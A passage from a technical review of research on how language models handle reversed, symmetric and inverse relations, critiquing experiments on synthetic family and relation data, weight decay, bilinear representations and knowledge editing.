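ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-4, so the underlying models don't explain all of the differences. An older system that combined BERT with hand-chosen linguistic features and was trained on the task had reached 0.903.

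The ratings test knowledge of sentence structure as well as verbs. Some of the sentences join the two participants with "and", as in "Oil and water don't mix", and swapping them makes little difference whatever the verb is. "John and Mary kissed" is also symmetric, but "John kissed Mary" does not imply that she kissed him back. Gemini missed this distinction in an example it made up to demonstrate its understanding of the task. It rated "Sarah hugs Ben" and "Ben hugs Sarah" as identical in meaning, although one person can hug another without being hugged back.

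People make the same kind of mistake. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-examined a set of short puzzles. In one puzzle, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, the question is whether Mary was kissed, and the expected answer is no. Participants who could not reread the statement answered 73.0% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 85.2% for those who could. GPT-4 scored 81%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got every puzzle right.

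In 40% of the puzzles, the question was about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually return. Human participants made more errors on these, as did the weakest chatbots, Bard and Gemini. Llama-2-70B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every puzzle, but it was less certain when the action was one people often return. Goldberg and colleagues see this as sensitivity to what usually happens rather than a defect peculiar to language models. A reader can reasonably guess that Alice kissed Mary back, even though the sentence does not entail it. This explanation does not apply to BERT's over-reversal, because its relations were meaningless strings.

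Usage doesn't justify reversing "part of" either, since nobody expects a car to be part of its wheel. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) asked models questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and, when they answered correctly, asked the swapped question. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both right. On about 1,000 pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 got 69% of pairs right when asked questions and 66% when asked to judge statements as true or false. The smaller Llama-2 models were near or below chance.

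Models over-reverse less often than these percentages suggest, because a model also fails the test if it gets the first question wrong, and many ConceptNet parts are technical or obscure. A further experiment reduces this problem by having the models name the parts themselves. In a sample of about 4,000 parts that GPT-4 listed, 97.5% were correct, but it passed both tests on only 81% of its own parts when asked questions and 75% when judging statements. GPT-4 therefore sometimes named a correct part and then either denied that it was a part or accepted the swapped version. Proietti and Lenci also compared the probabilities that the two Llama-2 models gave to each sentence and its swapped version. The right order was more probable for about three quarters of the pairs, a better result than when those models were asked directly.

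Language models also make the opposite error, failing to reverse a relation that is symmetric. Contradiction is symmetric, since if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) checked whether language models judged contradictions between mathematical sentences the same way in both orders, and found 49 inconsistencies in a reported 495 pairs. (It also describes the total as 5 times 93, which is 465, but the rate is about one in ten either way.) Human annotators of an earlier dataset had been less consistent.

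### Choosing the right inverse

For an inverse pair, a model has to match each of two relation words to the right order. In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023), where "converse" means inverse, GPT-4 scored well below random guessing on converse relations when given no worked examples, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. The paper suggests this is because larger models rely more on patterns memorised in training, which can conflict with the task they are given. A score below chance does imply some systematic tendency, since a model that was only guessing would be right about half the time.

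Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, though only small open ones with up to about 8 billion parameters. Their 5,457 examples cover 27 relation labels. Each question gives a sentence, asks for the relation from one entity to the other, and offers the expected relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every relation equal weight. On FewRel, one of their two sources, the scores in percent without definitions of the relations were:

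| Model | First entity to second | Second entity to first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.71 | 67.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.66 | 52.87 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.61 | 47.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.27 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 2.72 |

The difference between the two directions was statistically significant on FewRel. On TekGen, the other source, it was significant only when placeholders such as "XXX" replaced the names.

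Lack of knowledge can't explain the lowest scores, because a model that picked among three options at random would be right about a third of the time. Qwen2.5 and Mistral must have had a systematic problem, either with the direction of the labels or with giving an answer that the scoring accepted. When the prompt included definitions, Qwen2.5's score for the second direction rose from 2.72% to 69.56%. The one-line definitions probably reduced that problem rather than teaching the model what a father is.

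The labels can also be ambiguous. One of Efeoglu and Paschke's examples is a sentence about the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The expected answer for the relation from Aage to Niels is "child", which makes sense if it means that Aage is the child of Niels. But the definition in the prompt says that the subject *has* the object as a child, which would make Aage the parent. By that definition the right answer is "father", which the benchmark counts as wrong. If other examples follow the same pattern, a model that applied the definitions correctly would lose points, and the scores would partly measure agreement with a labelling convention.

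## GPT-style models trained on friends, spouses and fathers

Kassner and colleagues taught BERT one logical rule at a time, whereas Zhu and colleagues taught symmetric relations and inverse pairs together to small GPT-style models trained from scratch. Berglund and colleagues had suggested testing other types of relation as future work, and Zhu and colleagues tested two. They conclude that reversal fails because of name order, and that symmetric relations and inverse pairs behave alike. Their evidence on name order is strong within the experiment, but the two kinds of relation behave alike only when the model has plenty of training data.

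### The three types of graph

The data consist of small graphs, each describing three invented people, their jobs and how they are related. In one of the paper's examples, Edward is the husband of Gabriel, and Gabriel is the friend of Michael. In each graph, the first two people form one of three inverse pairs (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), and the second and third have one of three symmetric relations (friend, brother or spouse). The jobs come from a list of 300 real occupations. Each full name has three parts, each drawn from its own list of 100, which allows a million combinations.

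There are three types of graph:

| Type | Facts about pairs of people | Jobs | Use | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train Graph | both directions | yes | training text and practice questions | varied, up to 200,000 |
| Evaluation Graph | one direction | yes | training text only | 500 |
| In-context graph | one direction | no | test prompts only | not in the training text |

The Train Graphs supply the two-way examples, and the Evaluation Graphs hold out one direction.

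A program turns each graph into paragraphs. For each fact about two people, it picks one of four wordings, such as "A is the father of B" or "A acts in the role of father to B", all of which put A first. It then shuffles the sentences and repeats the process to make several versions of the paragraph. Zhu and colleagues call the number of versions the number of templates, although there are always four sentence wordings. A model trained with "three templates" reads three different paragraphs about the same three people.

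The shuffling slightly weakens the control over name order. In an evaluation paragraph, "B is a bus driver" may come before "A is the father of B", so B's name is already in the text when the model predicts A's. For the inverse pairs, this happens in about two thirds of the paragraphs, because B appears in two other sentences that may come earlier. The model therefore gets some training in predicting A after B.

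Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers, such as "Who is the father of B?" with the answer "A". All of these came from the Train Graphs, so the models learned how to answer questions without seeing questions about anyone in an Evaluation Graph. A fifth of these questions was enough for high accuracy.

### Recall and implied facts

If the training text says that A is the father of B, there are four questions to ask about them:

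| | Question gives A (forward) | Question gives B (reverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | "A is the father of who?" | "Who is the father of B?" |
| Implied fact | "Who is the son of A?" | "B is the son of who?" |

The questions about symmetric relations follow the same pattern, with "friend" in place of both "father" and "son".

With 2,000 Train Graphs, the standard 12-layer model answered more than 95% of forward queries about implied facts correctly, for both kinds of relation. Zhu and colleagues take success on these queries as a sign that a model has learned what the relation words mean. But the model could succeed without learning this, because each person in the evaluation sentences comes before at most one other person. To name A's son, wife or friend, the model only has to give the one name it has seen after A's.

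In the Train Graphs, Gabriel's name comes first in both "Gabriel is the wife of Edward" and "Gabriel is the friend of Michael", so the model needs the relation word to predict which name follows. The evaluation questions do not test whether it has learned to use that word. When Zhu and colleagues gave models trained on 2,000 graphs a fact about new people in the prompt, accuracy was close to 0%. The 95% result is therefore better evidence that the models memorized which name followed which than that they learned what the father and son relations mean.

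Recall of stated facts was above 95% for jobs but only about 50% for people. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual recall question about people as a reverse query, which probably explains the low score. If the 50% comes only from reverse queries, it is still much better than the near-zero scores of other autoregressive models, perhaps because of the shuffled paragraphs. Training also involved a great deal of repetition, with about 2,000 passes through the whole corpus in the best run with 2,000 graphs.

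Accuracy on both stated and implied facts fell as the number of Train Graphs grew, and accuracy on implied facts was below 5% at 200,000 graphs. The number of Evaluation Graphs stayed at 500, so their share of the graphs fell from 20% to about 0.25%. At 50,000 graphs, adding layers improved recall, even beyond 30 layers, which suggests that the smaller models lacked the capacity to store all the individual facts. A low score on implied facts can therefore mean that the model has not retained the premise, even if it has learned the rule.

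### New people in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested the models on new people. Before fine-tuning, the models completed a sentence after a prompt that stated the premise, and after fine-tuning they answered a question about the premise.

These scores rose with more data while recall fell. With ten paragraphs per graph, a model trained on 2,000 graphs completed almost none of the sentences correctly. At 5,000 graphs it scored 18% on inverse pairs and 34% on symmetric relations, and at 10,000 it scored 95% and 97%. Accuracy on the question version improved only after 20,000 graphs and was still rising when it reached about 85%. More paragraphs about the same people did not make up for having too few people, since accuracy with 2,000 graphs stayed at zero even with 100 paragraphs for each.

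The new names recombined familiar parts. Zhu and colleagues say that no full name appears in more than one type of graph because they sampled the names independently, but independent samples can overlap. If all the names came from the same million combinations, about 3% of the test names would also appear in 10,000 Train Graphs by chance. That overlap is too small to explain scores of 95% and 97%, but it would rise to about 45% with 200,000 graphs.

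Some models could apply the rule to a statement in the prompt but not to one they had to recall. Two-layer models trained on more than 10,000 Train Graphs correctly completed up to about 85% of the sentences about new people, but scored close to zero on implied facts about the evaluation people. In a 12-layer model trained on 20,000 graphs, completion accuracy jumped to nearly 100% after about 20 passes through the data, before accuracy on implied facts improved. Zhu and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise after long training.

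The researchers also applied the model's output step at each layer to see how highly it ranked the first part of the correct name. In models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 graphs, the ranking improved sharply from about the fifth layer and was close to first by the last. With 2,000 graphs, it started to improve only around the eighth layer and then worsened in the last two. The model trained on 5,000 graphs had a steady pattern like that of the successful models, but its accuracy was low, so a steady pattern is not enough to produce the correct answer.

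### Whether the two kinds behave alike

Zhu and colleagues base their claim that the two kinds behave alike on the forward and reverse queries, where the scores were similar. Their completion scores for new people show a clear difference. With 10,000 Train Graphs, accuracy depended on the number of paragraphs per graph:

| Paragraphs per graph | Inverse pairs | Symmetric relations | Difference in points |
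|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.50% | 18.67% | 5.17 |
| 3 | 30.22% | 52.00% | 21.78 |
| 5 | 66.61% | 89.56% | 22.95 |
| 10 | 95.00% | 97.00% | 2.00 |

The model does better on symmetric relations in every row, as it did with 5,000 graphs. The difference in the last row is small partly because both scores are close to the maximum. The rows for three and five paragraphs suggest that inverse pairs take more data to learn, which is not apparent from the last row alone.

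The scores come from 1,800 prompts for inverse pairs and 900 for symmetric relations, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain a difference of more than 20 points. Chance in training is harder to rule out, since Zhu and colleagues report most of their results from a single run because of the cost. Accuracy rises steeply in this range, so if one kind of relation starts to improve slightly earlier in a particular run, the scores can be far apart for a while even though both end up near 100%. All five comparisons favour symmetric relations, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

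Symmetric relations also have an advantage in the data because the model sees each symmetric relation word about twice as often as each inverse one, as in Kassner and colleagues' corpora. If only this frequency mattered, inverse pairs at 10,000 graphs would do about as well as symmetric relations at 5,000. But the inverse pairs scored 95% and the symmetric relations 34%, so the total amount of text must also matter. A fairer comparison would keep that total fixed and include twice as many graphs for each inverse pair as for each symmetric relation.

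Zhu and colleagues also report results for GPT-2, which was pretrained on ordinary English text. With 50,000 graphs, it scored 99.32% and 98.89% on the two kinds. These scores are too close to 100% to show whether one kind is easier to learn. A test with a few hundred graphs would be more informative, because GPT-2 may have already learned in pretraining that "husband" goes with "wife".

### Forward and reverse queries

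The models were far less accurate on reverse queries than on forward ones, for both stated and implied facts. Within each direction, they scored similarly on symmetric relations and inverse pairs.

The model answers "Who is the father of B?" much less accurately than "Who is the son of A?", even though the father question requires no knowledge of inverses and the son question asks for a statement the model has never read. If the main problem were a missing connection between "father" and "son", we would expect the son question to be harder.

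This argument holds even if the model did not understand the question about the son. Even if it just gave the only name it had seen after A's, it could still retrieve a name in the trained order and had much more trouble in the other order. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with celebrities and their parents. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked for the withheld facts only in reverse queries, so the failures of their ordinary autoregressive models do not separate the two causes in this way.

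The form of the questions doesn't explain the result either. The practice questions that Zhu and colleagues print all have the form "Who is the father of B?", with the question word at the start. Reverse queries have this familiar form for stated facts, while forward queries have it for implied facts. If familiarity were the main influence, the models would do better on reverse queries for stated facts, but they did worse on reverse queries for both kinds of fact.

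For symmetric relations, the reverse queries keep the same relation word, so a model that has trouble only with changing "father" to "son" should have no trouble with them. Zhu and colleagues rely on this point when they attribute the failures to order. Failures on these queries show that a model can fail without a change of relation word, but such a change might still cause failures of its own, particularly in a model that has seen few examples of the inverse pair.

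### Jobs in both orders

Zhu and colleagues present the job facts as evidence that training on both orders removes most of the reversal problem. One of the four job wordings puts the job first, as in "chef is the job of A", and the other three put the person first. Accuracy was nearly the same on what Zhu and colleagues call forward and reverse questions.

However, the forward question ("A's job is what?") and the reverse question ("What is the job of A?") both give A's name and ask for the occupation, which is also the order of three of the four training sentences. The equal scores therefore show that the model can handle two forms of question, but not that it can go from an occupation to a person.

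A real reverse query, such as "Who is a chef?", would have many correct answers. Even with only 2,000 Train Graphs, 7,500 people have jobs in the training text, about 25 for each of the 300 occupations. To test both orders properly, the corpus would need facts that each identify one person, such as employee numbers, presented in one order for some people and in both orders for others. The job questions do not test whether training on both orders helps, though other experiments support that claim and it may well be correct.

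### The diffusion comparison

Zhu and colleagues also trained a masked diffusion model about the same size as the standard GPT-style model. Its accuracy on recall questions about people was nearly the same in both directions. It did about 4% better on average in the reverse direction, perhaps because the known name in reverse questions is right next to the place for the answer.

The diffusion model's training text was arranged slightly differently from the autoregressive model's, so the two models differ in their data as well as their training method. If a complete paragraph contains both "A is the friend of B" and "B is the friend of A", the diffusion model can restore a name hidden in one sentence from the other. To make this harder, Zhu and colleagues used complete paragraphs for a quarter of its training data, single sentences for another quarter, and incomplete paragraphs for the remaining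 half.

They had trouble fine-tuning the diffusion model and caution that the results support only a rough conclusion about the gap between directions. Yet they describe the model as immune to the reversal curse at every scale they tried. That claim is too broad, because they compared the directions only on stated facts, in a small model trained on artificial text. The larger diffusion models that Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned still did clearly worse in the reverse direction.

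*DiffER* proposes hiding and predicting whole names at once so that masks don't split them. The names in Zhu and colleagues' data have three parts, so their random masks must often have split names too, but there was still almost no gap. The single sentences in their training data may have helped, or the names may have been easier because each part came from a list of only 100.

### Relations that always reverse

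All the relations between people in this corpus can be reversed in some way, and the rules are simpler than in English. The model always learns that if A is the father of B, then B is A's son, and that "brother" works in both directions. Names do not indicate sex. If the program chooses the relations evenly, the second person is somebody's wife or niece and also somebody's "brother" in about two ninths of the graphs. This does not matter to a model that starts with no knowledge of English, because the text is consistent with the rules. But its high scores do not show that it could learn when "brother" reverses in English.

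The corpus also has no relation like "admires" for testing over-reversal. Kassner and colleagues had measured over-reversal in BERT, but Zhu and colleagues do not report a comparable test. They could have run one with their existing relations by giving the model "A is the father of B" and asking it to complete "B is the father of ____". If it answered A, it would be treating "father" as symmetric. They list antisymmetric relations as untested in their limitations section.

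No relation was held out either. All nine relation words appear in both directions in the Train Graphs, so the tests with new people require the model to apply a familiar relation to unfamiliar names. If "friend" and "spouse" appeared in both directions but "brother" in only one, the model might guess that "brother" also allows the names to swap. If "uncle" and "niece" never appeared together for the same pair of people, the model would have much less to go on, because nothing in the training data would show that "niece" is the word it needs. Inverse pairs and symmetric relations are most likely to differ when a relation is held out in this way, and the two-way examples prevent that.

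Those examples make the experiment a good test of name order, because without them the model might fail simply from not knowing how the relation words pair up. They also limit what the results show about pretrained models. A large model has probably seen "father" and "son" together many times, but less common pairs of relation words only rarely. If it fails to reverse a fact that uses a less common pair, it may not know the inverse word, it may lack practice at going from the second name to the first, or both. The GPT-2 scores do not show which, because Zhu and colleagues again taught the model the relations with thousands of two-way examples.

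One could ask a pretrained model the same four questions about newly learned facts, without giving it two-way examples, and include relations it has rarely seen in both directions. A model that lacked only the inverse word would recall "A is the father of B" from either name but fail on questions about B as a son. If name order were the only problem, the model would answer both forward questions and fail both reverse ones.

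## Families with the father and mother facts withheld

Zhu and colleagues' GPT-style models answered reverse queries much less accurately than forward ones, even though the training data included facts about other people in both directions. Kim and colleagues trained similar models on invented families, and some of the models answered reverse queries almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues attribute this success to weight decay, a common training setting, and to how those models learned to represent relations.

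### The families

There are 1,000 families of ten people. Each family contains three married couples, each with one son and one daughter. Two of the couples are the parents of the husband and wife in the third. The facts use eight relation words: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. "Curtis Scott Wall son Jacob Scott Wall" means that Curtis's son is Jacob.

A complete family has 36 facts. For 500 families, Kim and colleagues included all 36 in the training data, which provides examples of parent-child relations stated in both directions. For the other 500, they left out the 12 father and mother facts and used them as the test. The son and daughter facts for these families remain in the training data, so the test withholds only one direction of the parent-child relation.

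Each document contains all the available facts about one family, and Kim and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. The shuffling weakens the control over name order, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' paragraphs. The query "Jacob Scott Wall father ____" puts Jacob before Curtis, but so does any document in which "Jacob Scott Wall wife Jamie Scott Wall" comes before the first mention of Curtis. The documents for these 500 families never contain the words "father" or "mother".

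None of the eight relations is symmetric. Husband and wife are an inverse pair, and so are brother and sister in these data, because every pair of siblings is a boy and a girl. The data contain no identity statements either.

### Inferring a father

In the paper's example, the model has to infer that C's father is B from the facts that A's husband is B and B's son is C. For the Scott Wall family, these facts are "Emily's husband is Curtis" and "Curtis's son is Jacob". Inverting the son fact shows that Curtis is Jacob's parent. The marriage fact shows that Curtis is a man, so he is Jacob's father.

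The model could also start from "Emily's son is Jacob". Inverting this makes Emily a parent of Jacob, and the marriage fact then links Emily to Curtis. This second step is composition, which means chaining two relations through a person they share. It works here because every mother's husband is the father of her children.

However, the model may not need the marriage fact. Kim and colleagues drew men's and women's first names from separate lists of 100, so each name occurs in about 50 families. A model could learn that Curtis is a man's name, invert the son fact, and choose the parent with a male name. High accuracy on this test is therefore stronger evidence of inversion than of composition.

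### Weight decay

Weight decay slightly shrinks every weight in the network at each training step. In the method Kim and colleagues used, a step has roughly the form

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − (the adjustment that reduces the error),

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With λ = 1 and their peak learning rate of 0.0003, each weight loses 0.03% of its value per step unless the training data push it back. This favours solutions that fit the data with small weights. One rule that covers thousands of facts may need less total weight than thousands of separately memorised facts, which is the usual explanation for why weight decay can help a model generalise.

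Kim and colleagues trained 27 models from scratch, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. They used three random seeds for each of nine weight decay values (0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6). All 27 models learned the training facts with 100% accuracy. With weight decay below 1, every model failed on the withheld facts. At higher values, some models reached near-perfect accuracy on the withheld facts and others failed.

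The successful runs show that an autoregressive model can learn to answer these reverse queries without reversed text or masking, so Kim and colleagues are right that the reversal curse is not an inherent limit of the architecture. But strong weight decay was not sufficient, since runs that differed only in their random seed could end up at opposite extremes. Three seeds per value are also too few to show how the chance of success changes with weight decay. These weight decay values may not suit fine-tuning a pretrained model, as Ma and colleagues did on husbands and wives.

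A failing model may have learned very little about who is whose parent. The query includes the family name, and each family has three fathers, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right about a third of the time. The failing model that Kim and colleagues chose for closer study scored below 40%.

### What each kind of reversal requires of a matrix

To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues tested for a *bilinear* structure. It represents each person as a vector and each relation as a square matrix M, and gives the statement "the r of s is o" the score

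f(s, o) = sᵀMo.

The score should be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. To find someone's husband, one scores every candidate o and chooses the one with the highest score.

The score is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing:

sᵀMo = (sᵀMo)ᵀ = oᵀMᵀs.

The right-hand side is the score of a statement with the two people swapped and the matrix transposed, which means that its rows have become its columns. This determines what each kind of reversal requires:

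- For a symmetric relation, the score must stay the same when the people swap and the matrix does not change, so M = Mᵀ.
- For an inverse pair, the second relation must give the swapped people the score that the first gave them originally, so its matrix must be Mᵀ.
- For an identity statement, the name and the description refer to one thing, so they should have the same vector.

Kim and colleagues state the rule for inverses. They did not test identity statements, and the condition for them is an interpretation.

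Suppose that there are only two people, Anna = (1, 0) and Ben = (0, 1), and that Ben is Anna's husband. With the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon, the scores are:

| Relation | Matrix | Anna's … is Ben | Ben's … is Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| husband | [0 1; 0 0] | 1 | 0 |
| wife | [0 0; 1 0] | 0 | 1 |
| spouse | [0 1; 1 0] | 1 | 1 |

The matrix for "wife" is the transpose of the one for "husband". The matrix for "spouse" is their sum, which is its own transpose. If Ben is Anna's husband, a model that used the spouse matrix for "husband" would over-reverse and also output that Anna is Ben's husband.

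Suppose that Anna is also "the director of the clinic". If this description has the same vector as Anna, (1, 0), everything the model has stored about Anna is also available from the description, including that her husband is Ben. If the description has a separate vector, even a perfect matrix for "husband" does not help the model connect the description to Anna. The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is enough to represent the relation "is". *Prior Bilinear Based Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) proves that, in one constrained bilinear model, this is the only matrix that can represent the relation of each thing to itself. On this account, a model learns to reverse an identity statement by merging two vectors and an inverse pair by linking two matrices.

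Transposition alone is not enough for the withheld facts. "Jacob's parents" is the transpose of "son", but it gives Curtis and Emily the same score. Multiplying by the matrix for "husband" then picks out Curtis, because he is Emily's husband and has no husband himself. If the people's vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the rule for all children is

M_father = (M_son + M_daughter)ᵀ M_husband.

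Every matrix on the right belongs to a relation that the training data include for all 1,000 families. (Kim and colleagues write such products in the opposite order, as is usual for functions, but with the score sᵀMo the first step has to come first.)

### Testing for the structure

Kim and colleagues looked for this structure in the models' internal states at the end of each person's name. They compared a failing model with one that scored above 98%, and tried three ways of predicting the object of a fact from its subject. Guessing among the three plausible candidates in a family would again be right a third of the time.

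| Test | Assumption | Result for the successful model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | o ≈ Ws + b, with W and b fixed for each relation | near or below a third |
| Offset | o ≈ s + v, with v fixed for each relation | near or below a third on average |
| Bilinear | sᵀMo is highest for the right person | above 95% at its peak, in layers 6–9 |

The bilinear test worked for all eight relations in the successful model and for none in the failing one. Kim and colleagues calculated the matrices from 125 families and tested them on 125 others, so each matrix had to work for new people. But all 250 families came from the half with complete facts. The test therefore shows how the model represents father facts that were in its training data, but does not directly show how it infers the withheld ones.

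Unlike the successful models, a few of the failing ones had learned linear maps from subject to object, though only for some relations. The map for "husband" does not determine the map for "wife", so this is what we might expect from a model that stores the two directions separately.

The offset test succeeded only for husband and wife. These relations can have an offset because they are inverses, so a vector v leads from one spouse to the other and −v leads back. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to symmetry, but a symmetric relation forces the offset towards zero, as it does in TransE and as *MDE* (2019) also points out. An offset for "son" would have to lead from both Curtis and Emily to Jacob, which would place the parents at the same point. This explains why parents and children have no offset, but not why brothers and sisters have none, since they are also paired one to one in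 these data.

If the model has learned inverse pairs as transposes, transposing the matrix for "husband" should give a matrix that finds wives. Kim and colleagues tested this for husband and wife and for brother and sister, in both directions. Accuracy was high in the same middle layers of the successful model and low in every layer of the failing one. They found the same pattern when they multiplied matrices to test four compositions, such as combining "mother" and "husband" to get "father". They did not transpose the matrices for sons and daughters, so they did not test the full combination that the withheld facts require.

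These results are compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that masked models seem to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. That finding came from the models' states just before they answered, and those states need not be similar for two relations whose matrices are transposes of each other. Kim and colleagues instead tested whether the vectors for two people fit a relation, using the same vector for a person as subject and as object.

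### Edits that spread to the reverse fact

A model that has linked "husband" with "wife" might update one when someone changes the other. Kim and colleagues edited one fact, replacing a woman's husband with another member of the family, and then asked the model about facts that follow from the edit: the new husband's wife, his children, and the children's father. They made each edit by fine-tuning part of one layer on the new statement, and tried all 12 layers for each of 50 edits per model.

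Both the failing and the successful models learned the new husband almost perfectly, but only the successful models also changed the related facts, and they did less damage to unrelated ones. Across models, the best score on the bilinear test closely predicted the best score on the related facts (R² = 0.939). If the models fall into two groups, one that does well on both and one that does badly on both, the gap between the groups could produce most of this correlation. Kim and colleagues did not remove the bilinear structure from a successful model to see if edits stopped spreading, so the structure may accompany the ability to spread edits without causing it.

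The edits spread best when made in layers 1–4, before the layers where the bilinear structure is clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to reach a person's representation while the model is still forming it.

An edit can give a woman a new husband who is already married to someone else. The measure of damage within the family leaves out all facts about him, so it does not show what happened to his old marriage. The rules of these data also always make him the father of the woman's existing children, which a new husband usually is not in real life. The appendix describes him as a "female entity", probably by mistake, since the expected answers make him a father.

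Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, work out what a model would need for edits to spread in this way automatically. For a small change Δθ to the weights, the score of a fact q changes by about

Δs(q) ≈ ⟨φ_q, Δθ⟩,

where φ_q is the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that score fastest. If the reverse fact is to change by the same amount whatever the edit, the two facts must have the same gradient. Chang and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the gradient then divides into two kinds of term. In one, neither the pair of people nor the relation is affected by the swap. In the other, swapping the people changes the sign, and replacing the relation by its inverse changes it back.

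The two-person example divides in the same way. Let P = [0 ½; ½ 0] and Q = [0 ½; −½ 0]. Then "husband" is P + Q, "wife" is P − Q, and "spouse" is 2P. Swapping Anna and Ben reverses the sign of Q's contribution, and changing "husband" to "wife" reverses it again. A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so its Q part is zero. In these terms, a symmetric relation is simpler than an inverse pair, because the model only needs to learn P. For an inverse pair, it must also learn that Q has opposite signs for the two words.

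Chang and colleagues compared the gradients of facts and their negations in Qwen3 and Olmo3 models, but did not measure whether real models give a fact and its reverse the same gradient. Ideally, a fact and its negation would have opposite gradients, with a cosine similarity of −1, but the measured similarity was around 0.85. They also prove that no non-trivial representation can meet their conditions for both negation and composition. This need not conflict with Kim and colleagues' edits that spread from a husband to a father, because the proof concerns arbitrary small edits in a model that also handles negation. Kim and colleagues' data contain no negation, and their edits were specific and could take several steps.

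### Learning about people instead of names

Wang and Sun (2025) offer a related explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* A transformer forms one representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce it. Ordinary training doesn't require the two to match. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model may therefore have attached the fact only to the representation it uses to produce her name as an answer, and not to the one it forms when it reads her name in a question.

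To test this, they replaced names with single units, one for each person and each relation, each with its own vector. They trained a standard GPT-2-style model to predict the object of each fact. The data contained six pairs of inverse relations, and each relation linked every person to exactly one other. They trained the model on both directions of some people's facts and only one direction of other people's, then tested it on the missing direction.

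Wang and Sun report the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking. It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Models with 1 to 18 layers, trained with 2,500 to 100,000 people in the two-way examples, scored between 0.81 and 0.975. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from any point in training, chosen using the test facts, but the models clearly learned to reverse.

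Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-part name, with each part shared by ten people, and trained models to predict the names in the ordinary way. Reverse accuracy fell to 0.0%, whatever the depth of the model. Next they changed the design so that the model predicted the vector it forms when *reading* the other person's name, which gives people the same kind of representation as subject and as answer. This restored much of the ability, but less so in deeper models:

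| Prediction layers for each name-reading layer | 1 name-reading layer | 2 name-reading layers | 3 name-reading layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

They blame the decline on interference between similar names. If two people a and b activate the name-reading layer in patterns α and β, one training step of size η changes the representation of a by

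Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the model's error. The last term is what b's facts contribute. It disappears only if the two patterns do not overlap, so learning about Tom Smith can disturb what the model knows about Tom Stone. Two further results support this. When more people shared each part of a name, scores fell, in deeper models almost to zero. When Wang and Sun replaced part of the name-reading layers with a memory that keeps a separate entry for each name, scores rose sharply, although the number of parameters was about the same. The memory did not help a model trained to predict names in the ordinary way, which suggests that the mismatch between reading and answering is the more basic problem.

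Kim and colleagues' successful models read ordinary names and predicted them one token at a time, so some transformers can learn reversal from names. Weight decay may partly explain why Wang and Sun's models failed with names. Wang and Sun list a value of 0.25, and Kim and colleagues' models failed at 0.1 and 0.5. But Wang and Sun's models without names succeeded at 0.25, and the two studies used different learning rates, so the values are not directly comparable. The family documents also mention the same people many times in varying order, which may help a model form one representation of each person. Training on Wang and Sun's names with stronger weight decay, and on the families with each fact in a separate document, would show which difference matters.

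Wang and Sun treat "A is B" as the special case of a symmetric relation, but their reversal experiments use only inverse pairs. Their best illustration of a shared representation is about identity. People who read about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics, and separately about the city where the French Revolution was decided, connect both descriptions to Paris. The memory that worked so well for inverse pairs gives every name a separate entry, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that it would impede learning when one thing has two names. A design that helps a model reverse "husband" and "wife" could therefore make it worse at learning that Daphne Barrington and the director of "A Journey Through Time" are the same person.

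## Adding sentences that map a name to itself

Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to a mismatch between how a transformer represents a name when reading it and when producing it. A sentence such as "The name of Alice is Alice" trains the model to read a name and then produce the same name, without stating whom Alice married. Ma and colleagues added such sentences to facts about couples and about parents and children. A small Llama model then answered about half of the reverse queries correctly, compared with almost none when trained on the forward facts alone. Ma and colleagues also prove that these sentences help in a one-layer model. Their co-author Hanlin Zhu had earlier led a study of why forward facts alone do not help models answer reverse queries.

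### Why training on one order leaves the other unchanged

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculated how each training step changes a model's weights. Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. The score for token y following token x is xᵀΘy, where x and y are the tokens' fixed vectors and Θ is the matrix that training adjusts.

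If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score is one entry of Θ. Θ is then a lookup table with a row for each input token and a column for each possible next token. A training step on A followed by B raises the entry in row A and column B, and lowers the rest of row A. The probability of A after B depends on row B, which this step does not change.

The training data contain every other pair in both orders, but these examples change only the rows for their own names. In the matrix account of Kim and colleagues' family models, by contrast, the models learn the people's vectors, so one matrix can fit new people.

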